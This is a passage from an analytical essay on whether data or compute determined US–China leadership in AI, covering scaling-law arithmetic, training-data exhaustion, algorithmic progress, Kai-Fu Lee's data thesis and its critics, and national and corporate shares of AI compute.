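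### A worked example

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens (D) for every parameter (N) became the industry's rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. With 10^24 FLOP of compute, that is about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. Using ten times as much compute requires only √10, or about 3.2, times as much text.

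| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens of text | Share of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2% |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion | 61% |

The last column uses the best-known estimate of how much usable human text is public. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. GPT-3 used a thousandth of that. For most of the period the forecasts covered, developers who got more chips could find enough text to train on, but extra text was of little use without more chips.

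The 2022 correction made text more important than it had looked in 2020, when ten times the compute seemed to need only twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more work on collecting data. But the text was mostly public, and the formulas have no separate term for the proprietary consumer data that several forecasters had in mind.

### Is the text running out?

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. They raised the estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. In 2024, they forecast that developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

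The date depends on how developers train their models. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text than the rule suggests. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens of text instead of 18 trillion.

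Training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, starting from 10^26 FLOP in 2025, training would use up 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years at 20 tokens per parameter, or about two years at Llama's ratio. Both dates fall within the range Villalobos and colleagues gave, but the calculation assumes that all the extra compute goes into training on text.

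High-quality training text may already be scarce. *RePro* (2025) describes frontier training as limited by data, because the web pages that pass a quality filter contain fewer tokens than developers want to use. Its method uses a language model to rewrite pages, then filters the rewritten text and adds the best of it to the training data. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that such *synthetic data* can fully replace human text in the first stage of training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster without producing a better final model. New human text is also harder to identify, because AI has written about half of new web articles since early 2025.

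None of this need stop progress, because developers can keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues thought this could be worth up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

### Compute beyond reading text

Developers now also spend compute in ways that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 leave out. One is reinforcement learning, which follows a model's training on text. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt uses compute but no new web text. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way. Developers still need data in the form of checkable problems, but the amount is small beside the trillions of tokens used in the first stage. According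 to Stanford HAI, synthetic data also works better in this stage than in the first.

The other new use of compute is in answering users' questions. *Reasoning models* write out long working before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Electricity use gives a rough idea of the difference. According to Stanford HAI, GPT-5 uses about 8 watt-hours to answer a medium-length question at the low setting and 22 at the high one. The weights are the same at both settings, so a company with more chips can offer more reasoning from the same model. Within months, answering questions with a widely used model can take more energy than training it did.

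The leading American companies publish so little about their models that outsiders can't say how the companies divide their compute among these uses or how much each use contributed to recent progress. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared, but larger training runs and better methods also contributed to the rise.

### How fast methods improve

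A scaling law describes one set of methods, and better methods shift the whole curve. *Algorithmic progress* means reaching the same performance with less compute. In image recognition, the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured between 2012 and 2019 equals about 1.7-fold a year. Language models have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares 231 models and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

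*The Price of Progress* (2025) starts instead from the falling price of running open models and, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware, estimates progress of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares these two estimates with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and notes that the three agree closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one estimate is for training and another is for running a finished model.

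*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gives a far higher figure. It estimates that the least training compute needed to reach a given level on Artificial Analysis's index has fallen about 60-fold a year, though this depends partly on the author's subjective weighting of the levels. The figure is higher partly because MIRI counts developers who reach a level after somebody else has. They can copy published methods, train on the outputs of a stronger model, and tune their model for tests they know about.

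Which of these estimates is right matters a great deal for a country with fewer chips. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the compute that a rival used for its latest model, and never gets any more. The developer would need about 25 months to match that model if methods improve threefold a year, but about seven months if they improve 60-fold.

Better data also counts as algorithmic progress in these accounts. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes improvements in data quality as well as in algorithms and training techniques. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and poor text. It scored 78% on a mathematics competition where Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger, scored 93%. Stanford HAI calls results like these comparable, though Olmo made about three times as many mistakes. A developer who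 chooses data well can therefore save compute, which is a different advantage from having the most data.

### Why the formulas don't name a country

These laws relate loss to parameters, tokens and operations, and they work the same way in Beijing as in San Francisco. Baidu published its curves more than two years before OpenAI did, and all three groups made their results public. A forecaster who took the laws seriously in 2020 would have had good reason to expect compute to become scarce and valuable. To predict leadership, the forecaster would also have needed to know which companies could buy the chips, who would pay for them, how quickly better methods would spread, and whether a government would block the sales. The laws also predict only loss on a body of text, and two models with the same loss can differ in how well they write software or answer a customer.

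## Did data decide who leads?

Data did not decide which country built the best AI models. Developers trained language models mainly on web text that anyone could download, most of it in English. China's records of payments, meal deliveries and bicycle trips were of little use for that. Data from police forces did help Chinese companies in face recognition. Since 2025 developers have again been spending heavily on data, but much of the money now goes to experts who write and grade difficult tasks.

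### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Lee researched speech recognition and ran Google's business in China before he became an investor. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he argued that the great discovery, deep learning (machine learning with neural networks of many layers), had already happened and that the remaining work was to apply it. Yin (2020), in *Book review*, summarises Lee's comparison with electricity. Once Edison had harnessed it, thousands of engineers who understood it just well enough to use it put it into new devices. Lee expected AI to move likewise from an age of discovery to an age of implementation.

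Lee thought a successful AI system needed data, computing power and capable engineers. He thought computing power and engineering mattered only up to a threshold, beyond which the amount of data decided how accurate the system was. He therefore expected a few mid-level engineers with much more data to usually beat a world-class expert with less. His argument depends on the threshold, because without it data would be one useful input among several.

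Lee argued that China had far more data. In a December 2017 paper with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, he wrote that Chinese people used their phones to pay for goods 50 times as much as Americans did, for food delivery 10 times as much and for shared bicycles 300 times as much. Axios' *New paper* (2017) quotes their conclusion: "This single advantage will be insurmountable by other countries."

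Lee also thought Chinese data were richer. American internet companies mostly knew what people searched for, liked and watched. Chinese apps also recorded what people did offline, because users could hire someone through an app to queue at a hospital or clean out a cat's litter box, and then pay by phone. Chandler (2018) adds in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* that Chinese consumers seemed readier to trade privacy for convenience.

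This was a reasonable view of the AI products of 2018, and Baidu's learning curves from the year before also fitted it. But Lee had a financial interest in the conclusion, because his fund invested in Chinese start-ups. He still held this view after GPT-3 came out, saying in October 2020, "Data is what drives A.I., and China has more data than anyone else" (McGregor, 2020, *COVID gave China an edge in A.I. battle against the U.S.*).

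### Companies and governments that bet on data

Two other well-known claims about data concerned companies. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2016 that leading AI teams could copy one another's software within a year or two but could rarely get one another's data. He concluded that data protected many businesses from competitors better than software did. He also thought talent was scarce, because companies had to adapt the software to their own needs. In May 2017 The Economist called data the world's most valuable resource and described a feedback loop in which a company with more users collects more data and improves its product, which attracts more users. Its conclusion was about competition law, and neither the magazine nor Ng claimed that the country with the most data would lead.

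Governments thought about data in national terms. In *A European strategy for data*, published in February 2020, the European Commission accepted that a few large technology companies held much of the world's data, but expected more and more new data to come from factories, vehicles and public services, where European firms were strong. It planned shared pools of data for nine fields, including manufacturing, health and farming, and aimed for Europe's share of the data economy to at least match its economic weight by 2030.

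That target isn't due yet, and it concerns the data economy, not AI models. So far, industrial data has not made Europe a leader in models. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted three notable models from Europe in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China.

In April 2020 China's Communist Party and State Council listed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The government set up a National Data Administration in 2023, and since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. These were policies rather than forecasts, but they rested on the belief that a country can accumulate data and put it to many uses, which critics had already attacked.

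### What the critics said at the time

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago, gave the most careful answer to Lee. In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he compared data with labour, which contributes to an economy through workers' skills and their ability to move to where the work is, as well as their number. He then compared the United States and China on five dimensions of data.

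| Dimension | What it covers | Who had the advantage in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users a company can draw on | About even: WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly Chinese, and Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide |
| Depth | How many parts of a user's life the data record | China, because phones handled so many offline activities |
| Quality | Whether records are accurate, digital and consistently organised | United States, whose hospitals, companies and public offices had digitised earlier |
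| Diversity | How varied the people in the data are | United States, because its companies had users all over the world |
| Access | Whether companies can use data from public spaces | China, through its cameras and city partnerships |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective and measured little, but the distinctions were still useful. For example, a system trained on a billion Chinese faces will recognise Chinese people very well but may perform poorly in Ethiopia or Norway.

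AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a program could generate its own data. Sheehan ended by writing that if such methods proved widely useful, they could make data less important and raise the value of advanced semiconductors or research talent. This forecast held up, although the largest change at first came from a method he hadn't named, next-word prediction, which needs enormous amounts of text but no records of users.

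Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also called China's data advantage a myth in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* and said that computing power and talent might be just as valuable. She worried that American policymakers who believed the myth would shy away from privacy laws.

CSET's *Messier than Oil* (2020) examined whether China's data would help it build military AI. It argued that comparing total amounts of data was an oversimplification, because the advantage in any one application goes to the country that first has data for that application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. It also argued that commercial data would transfer poorly to military operations. The argument about totals held up, but outsiders can't check the claim about military use without access to military systems.

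Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, made the boldest counter-forecast in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They compared fears about China with American fears of Japanese computers in the 1980s. They thought data was of little use beyond the problem it was collected for, so surveillance records would not help China discover drugs or build self-driving cars. They expected the lead to go to whoever first made AI learn efficiently from little data. Abundant data might even hurt China, they thought, by tying it to methods that needed a lot of data and were about to reach their limits.

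Their forecast held up in part. The United States kept its lead, and consumer and surveillance data turned out to be specific to their uses. But the next breakthrough went in the opposite direction from the one they predicted. OpenAI had published GPT-3 three weeks before their article appeared, and its abilities came from much more text and compute.

### What language models learned from

Brown and colleagues reported that 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. Chinese made up about 0.1% in OpenAI's published count, though counting by words may understate Chinese, which has no spaces between them. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 gives almost 90% for English and 0.13% for Chinese. Very little of what these American models learned came from Chinese-language text from China.

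Chinese developers used more Chinese text, but they also started from the public web, whose English pages they could download as easily as American companies could. Lee himself founded 01.AI in 2023 to build language models. Its researchers reported in a 2024 paper that they trained their Yi models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, starting with pages from Common Crawl, the archive that had supplied most of GPT-3's text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages.

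There was also less public Chinese text than China's population would suggest. Chinese pages made up roughly 5% of Common Crawl in the early 2020s, compared with about 46% for English. The New York Times reported in 2024, using figures from the survey company W3Techs, that the share of the world's websites in Chinese had fallen from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3%. This is probably partly because Chinese users had moved much of their lives into a few phone apps, which Lee counted as an advantage. Programs that collect web pages can't read what people write inside those apps.

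Payment and delivery records could not replace text for training language models. A payment record gives a time, an amount, a shop and a customer, so a model that learns to predict the next payment learns about shopping habits, which is useful to a lender or a retailer. To predict the next word of a textbook, a model has to learn something about the subject. More payment and delivery records would not teach a model physics or grammar.

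The records may not have been worth as much as Lee thought, even for commercial uses. The economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, pointed out that Visa handled transactions on a similar scale to WeChat Pay. The owners of WeChat Pay and Alipay controlled most of China's phone payment data, so other Chinese firms could make little use of it. McAfee also argued in *Review of AI Superpowers* that if China's market was so unusual that only Chinese companies could succeed there, as Lee claimed, data from it would be nearly useless anywhere else.

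Lee's claim fails on all three questions set out earlier. China had more consumer data but did not lead. If "data" means public text, it can't explain the American lead either, because the United States had no exclusive hold on it. More compute also kept improving models well past any threshold Lee could have had in mind in 2018, as the scaling laws had predicted.

Within each country, too, the companies with the most users did not always lead. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it trained GPT-3, whereas Google and Facebook had billions of users. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot was a start-up founded in 2023. Tencent, which owns WeChat, topped none of the rankings of Chinese models described above. Alibaba and ByteDance have huge numbers of users and have built strong models, but they also had money and engineers.

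Lee's argument failed as a forecast of who would have the best models. The claim by Ng and The Economist that data protects companies held up only in part, because user data did not protect its owners from newcomers in language models.

Lee would probably answer that he was forecasting applications. "We're in a global race to see who can implement faster and better", he said in November 2018 (Fortune, 2018), and he denied that the race was about inventing. There is some support for that version. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts judged in June 2026 that China was ahead in everyday AI applications, while its models were close behind American ones. If they are right, Lee named the right leader in applications, but it is much less clear that data was the cause. Cheap open-weight models and intense competition between Chinese companies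 could also explain China's lead.

The opposite forecast, that Chinese data would be a handicap, has done no better. Roach (2023), an economist who taught a course on China at Yale, wrote that China had for years assumed that abundant data and weak privacy protection gave it a structural advantage. He thought language models undermined that assumption because they benefit from a free flow of ideas, which the Chinese government restricts. Chinese developers nevertheless came within months of the leading American models. They had to censor their models' output to users, but they could still train on foreign text.

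### Face recognition

The best evidence that data can make a difference comes from Chinese facial recognition companies. Police forces in China film the streets and hire private firms to analyse the video, which gives those firms access to data that nobody can buy. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Firms can also use the data, or algorithms trained on it, in products for other customers, such as software that follows shoppers around a store.

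In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman measured how much this helped. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also collected the firms' software registrations, which Chinese law requires for new releases, and used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

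The economists compared only firms that had won a first contract from a public security agency, because better firms win more contracts and comparing them with firms that had none would have been misleading. They classed a contract as data-rich if it came from an area with more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. They then measured how each firm's output changed after the contract. If money, reputation or political connections explained the gains, both groups should have gained about equally.

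Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, after allowing for trends that affected all firms. After a data-rich contract, the increase was about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products (about 0.8 to 2.9, based on the standard error) equals 20.2% of the firms' earlier commercial output. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products, a rise of 51.9%.

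The firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already made more software, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The result also held when the economists allowed for each firm's age, capital and earlier output. They also found that better business opportunities in the richer areas did not explain the gap.

The study counts products but doesn't measure how well they work, and the neural network that sorted them by customer was typically only 72% accurate. Because the study compares Chinese firms with each other, it can't show that data put China ahead of the United States. It does make that plausible for this one industry, since Chinese developers took the top five places in the US government's face-recognition tests in late 2018.

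This advantage was an example of Sheehan's "access" dimension. It came from a government that collected the data and shared it with contractors, and had little to do with phone payments or the number of people online. The firms that did best at recognising faces did not go on to lead in language models.

### Recommendations and self-driving cars

A large flow of data is decisive in services such as recommendation and web search. Recommendation systems come closest to the world Lee described. A video app learns from every clip that a user finishes or skips. McAfee explained that a constant supply of such data matters because it goes out of date quickly. A labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is almost as useful after fifty years, but information about which news story people want loses half its value in less than a day. In web search, the company with more queries finds out sooner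 what people are looking for.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is the obvious success. But its skill in building the recommendation algorithm transferred between countries much better than its data did. TikTok's recommendations in other countries depend on what users there watch, so Chinese data can't explain its popularity abroad. When ByteDance agreed in December 2025 to hand TikTok's American business to a joint venture, the plan was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

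Lee and Triolo judged that China was two years behind in self-driving cars but predicted that it would later at least share the lead. The prediction held up fairly well. Baidu said it was providing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo, Google's sister company, had reached about six months earlier. Lee and Triolo had also based their prediction on a reason unrelated to data, that Chinese officials would put fewer obstacles in the way.

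The American companies are a better test of whether data decided who led, and the one with the most data was not the first to offer driverless rides. Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software by 2025, and The Economist had used Tesla as an example of the feedback loop. Waymo had far fewer miles, about 100 million without a driver by July 2025. Yet Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, while Tesla started carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. Waymo also uses more kinds of sensor and maps its service areas in detail, so data was not the only difference between the two companies.

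### What Lee says now

In April 2023 Lee defended his view to Chris Evdaimon, a former colleague who had become an investor at Baillie Gifford. "I certainly stand by the point that data is the new oil," he said of his argument in *AI Superpowers* (Evdaimon 2023). He said the number of Chinese people online and the hours they spent on apps still favoured China, but conceded that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted. Regulators had stopped the largest apps from crushing smaller rivals, and a new privacy law limited how companies could use personal information. He thought China still had an advantage in some sectors, such as health care. This was a narrower claim than the one he made in 2017, when he called the advantage insurmountable.

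Lee's own company, 01.AI, gave up competing with the leading model developers after DeepSeek's success, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. It now adapts open-weight models for businesses and combines them with software that manages the customers' data. This is at least consistent with Lee's earlier view that money would come from applying AI.

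In 2026 Lee attributed China's progress mostly to how its engineers worked. According to a Chinese summary of his Bloomberg interview in September, he estimated that DeepSeek might have only 1% to 3% of the computing chips of its American rivals and still get nearly comparable results. He expected China to win the most users by offering models close to the best at a much lower price, as Google's Android did against the iPhone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* that in November Lee put Chinese open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the largest American companies and said that the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs. In 2018 he had argued that breakthroughs would matter less and less.

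### The return of data

Since about 2025, data has become scarce again in a different form. Developers have used much of the best public text, and reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program or an expert can check. Companies therefore pay doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers to write difficult tasks and grade the models' attempts. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies such experts, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025, according to TechCrunch, and investors valued it at $10 billion.

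Developers also buy *training environments*, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An environment for office work might contain a copy of an expenses system, a task such as finding a duplicate claim, and a program that checks the model's answer. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

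DeepSeek used only about 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming problems for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. By December 2025 it was training its V3.2 model with more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks, which it had generated largely by machine. A company can produce data on this scale without having 800 million users.

No country has an obvious lead in this market. American developers can spend more, but companies can hire experts in many countries. China has many science and engineering graduates and lower wages, and in 2024 its government chose seven cities as data-labelling centres. Developers rarely publish what they buy, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries' supplies of expert tasks. China may gain a lead in physical data for training robots because it has so many factories.

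In July 2026, *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) described a national effort by Chinese officials to assemble Chinese-language text collections, training datasets and technical standards. Analysts told the newspaper that language data was a "more winnable" contest for China than chips, but they listed scarcity and poor quality among the problems. Lee's forecast, by contrast, had assumed that China had more data than any other country. Better Chinese text should improve models' knowledge of China and the Chinese language, but no one has shown that it would make them better at programming or mathematics, where American models have led.

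User data may matter more in programming, where professionals constantly accept or reject a model's suggestions. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that its suggestion model handled over 400 million requests a day and that it was retraining the model on users' responses several times a day. This is the feedback loop The Economist described. It favours companies that already have popular products, so here a lead in data partly results from having a good model.

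Synthetic data depends even more on the other inputs. To produce many good practice problems, a developer needs a strong model that can write them, attempt them and discard the bad ones, and the chips to run it. In January 2020, Imbrie and colleagues named synthetic data as a trend to watch because it could reduce AI's reliance on huge datasets. It has done that to some extent, so a developer short of data can now make up part of the shortage with compute.

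## Did compute decide who leads?

The country with by far the most compute has the best models, so the few forecasters who named compute between 2018 and 2020 chose better than those who named data. Their quantitative predictions were less accurate. OpenAI's growth trend, extended to 2025, gives a training run about 50,000 times larger than the largest one known. America's sevenfold advantage in compute has produced a lead of several months, though a simple calculation would put it at well over a year.

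### Who named compute, and why

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute used in the best-documented large training runs since 2012. Compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, increasing 300,000 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whereas from 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years. Chips had become faster, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more of them at once. Until 2014 a large run used between one and eight graphics chips, and by 2016 it used up to 100. Amodei and Hernandez made no prediction about countries, but they thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest runs needed hardware worth only a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

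Tim Hwang, who directed a joint Harvard and MIT programme on AI ethics, had published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* two months earlier. He complained that writers on AI usually noted how much faster chips had become and then moved on. Hwang examined how chip design shapes the methods researchers try, where people can run trained models, and how the chip supply chain might affect the future of AI. He didn't predict who would lead, so his paper is too vague to test as a forecast, but he identified subjects that governments have argued about ever since.

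In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. In each field, these programs eventually lost to general methods that improved as computers got faster. GPT-3 soon showed the same thing for language. The essay is about methods, so it leads to a national forecast only if some countries can get far more computers than others.

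In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (April 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET calculated that using a specialised AI chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor was equivalent to 26 years of normal improvement in processors. They estimated that a developer using older AI chips would face costs and delays at least ten times greater, and pointed out that only the United States and a few allied democracies had the supply chains to make the best AI chips.

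Ben Buchanan of CSET made the case to a wider audience that August in "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He objected that policymakers treated compute as "a boring commodity, unworthy of serious attention" when it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". He argued by elimination, as Allen had for data, but did not assume that anybody could buy the hardware. He granted that China did well in both data and algorithms, which left compute as the input where the United States could hold an advantage.

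Buchanan had better evidence than anyone writing in 2018, because OpenAI had published its scaling laws and GPT-3 papers earlier in 2020. But Kai-Fu Lee could have read the same papers, and two months after Buchanan's article he was still saying that data drove AI.

Buchanan then joined the Biden White House, where he worked on the export controls on chips. Looking back in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that he had arrived in 2021 with hypotheses he believed but "couldn't prove to anyone", including the central importance of computing power, and that they had come true. He named OpenAI's scaling-law paper as probably the strongest technical signal. Buchanan was judging his own policy, but he defended it modestly, saying that a lead in compute gives the United States time and is worth nothing if the country doesn't use it.

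### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's trend is precise enough to check. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, took about 300,000 times as much, or 1.5 × 10^23. The largest known training run since then, according to Epoch AI, produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled about 27 times in the 93 months between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, growing by a factor of about 170 million.

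| Run | Date | OpenAI's trend (FLOP) | Actual (FLOP) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | starting point |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 270 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^26 | about 50,000 times |

A training run of 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP would have taken all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 about 20 years. Companies may have trained larger models than Grok 4 without disclosing it, but even if one used ten times as much compute, the trend's projection would still be 5,000 times too high.

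The trend failed almost at once, and by 2020 it overestimated compute by a factor in the hundreds, mostly because AlphaGo Zero had used so much compute for its time. GPT-3, one of the largest runs of 2020, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Compute has still grown quickly. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling about every five months. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 it rose 1,600-fold, or just over fourfold a year.

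OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is more than elevenfold growth a year. A developer can grow that fast while moving from two gaming cards to a few hundred chips, because the bill stays small, but not while moving from $1 billion worth of chips to $10 billion. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. Their forecast of continued rapid growth held up in part. Training compute kept growing quickly for years, but at less than half the yearly multiple they had measured.

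### The forecasters who expected growth to stall

In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, a July 2018 essay for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Ryan Carey calculated what it would cost to keep increasing compute at the rate of the time. If compute per run rises elevenfold a year and compute per dollar rises about 30% a year, spending per run has to rise about ninefold a year. Starting from $5 million of hardware, spending would reach about $30 billion after four years and more than $2 trillion after six. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another three and a half to ten years unless the economy changed drastically.

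Carey's prediction held up. If anything, he expected the trend to last longer than it did, since it had already broken by 2020. He predicted only that a particular growth rate would end, not that growth would.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a stronger claim in *AI and Compute* (January 2022), again for CSET. They calculated that if the 3.4-month doubling continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by mid-2026. They added that chips were in short supply and that it was getting harder to make thousands of them work on one model. They concluded that the next decade of AI could not rely only on adding compute, and urged policymakers to give more attention to talent and efficient algorithms.

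Lohn and Musser were right that the trend was unaffordable, but many readers took the paper to mean that compute was about to matter less. Instead, it mattered more over the next three and a half years. Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute as Gopher, DeepMind's large model of December 2021, which took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Lohn and Musser argued against the wrong trend, because a slower one that companies could afford was already under way. Their forecast was partly right. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning did contribute a good deal after 2022, as they had hoped, but in addition to much more compute.

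Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the same kind of argument at a larger scale, starting from how fast the leading developers' compute has grown. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so OpenAI grew partly by taking a larger share of the total.

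OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world does for long. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing this fast unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. Like Carey, though, Epoch AI doesn't predict that progress will stop, since companies would still have an enormous stock of chips to work with.

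### Who has the compute

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. They divide the number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100, so a million of Google's seventh-generation chips, which are 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a lot in practice. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

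As of October 2026, the United States had received 72% of the AI compute that reached any country since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are weaker models. It takes six or seven of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, to equal one H100.

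An earlier count gave China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. It counted large installations, while the customs estimate counts chips, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that China's share fell by a third in a year.

Counting by owner gives China a much smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. The estimate is based on chipmakers' reported sales, so it leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate for those is another 660,000, which would bring China's share to between 8% and 9%. Including the smuggled chips therefore removes most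 of the difference between the two counts. The range for smuggling is wide (290,000 to 1.6 million), so the combined share is only approximate.

Neither count includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice that American rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes. A Chinese developer training a model on rented chips in Malaysia, for example, adds nothing to China's share.

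Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter. The similarity between the 71% and the 72% that went to the United States is a coincidence, because the five companies have data centres in many countries and other American companies own chips too.

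The owners and users of compute also differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts compute under the cloud company that owns it, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of what they use. The next table therefore includes both owners and users.

| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Chips it owns, for all uses |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Chips it owns, for all uses |
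| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Chips it uses, mostly rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Chips it uses, mostly rented |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Chips it uses |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | Chips they own, without smuggled or rented ones |

OpenAI alone therefore had more compute at its disposal than all the companies in China legally owned.

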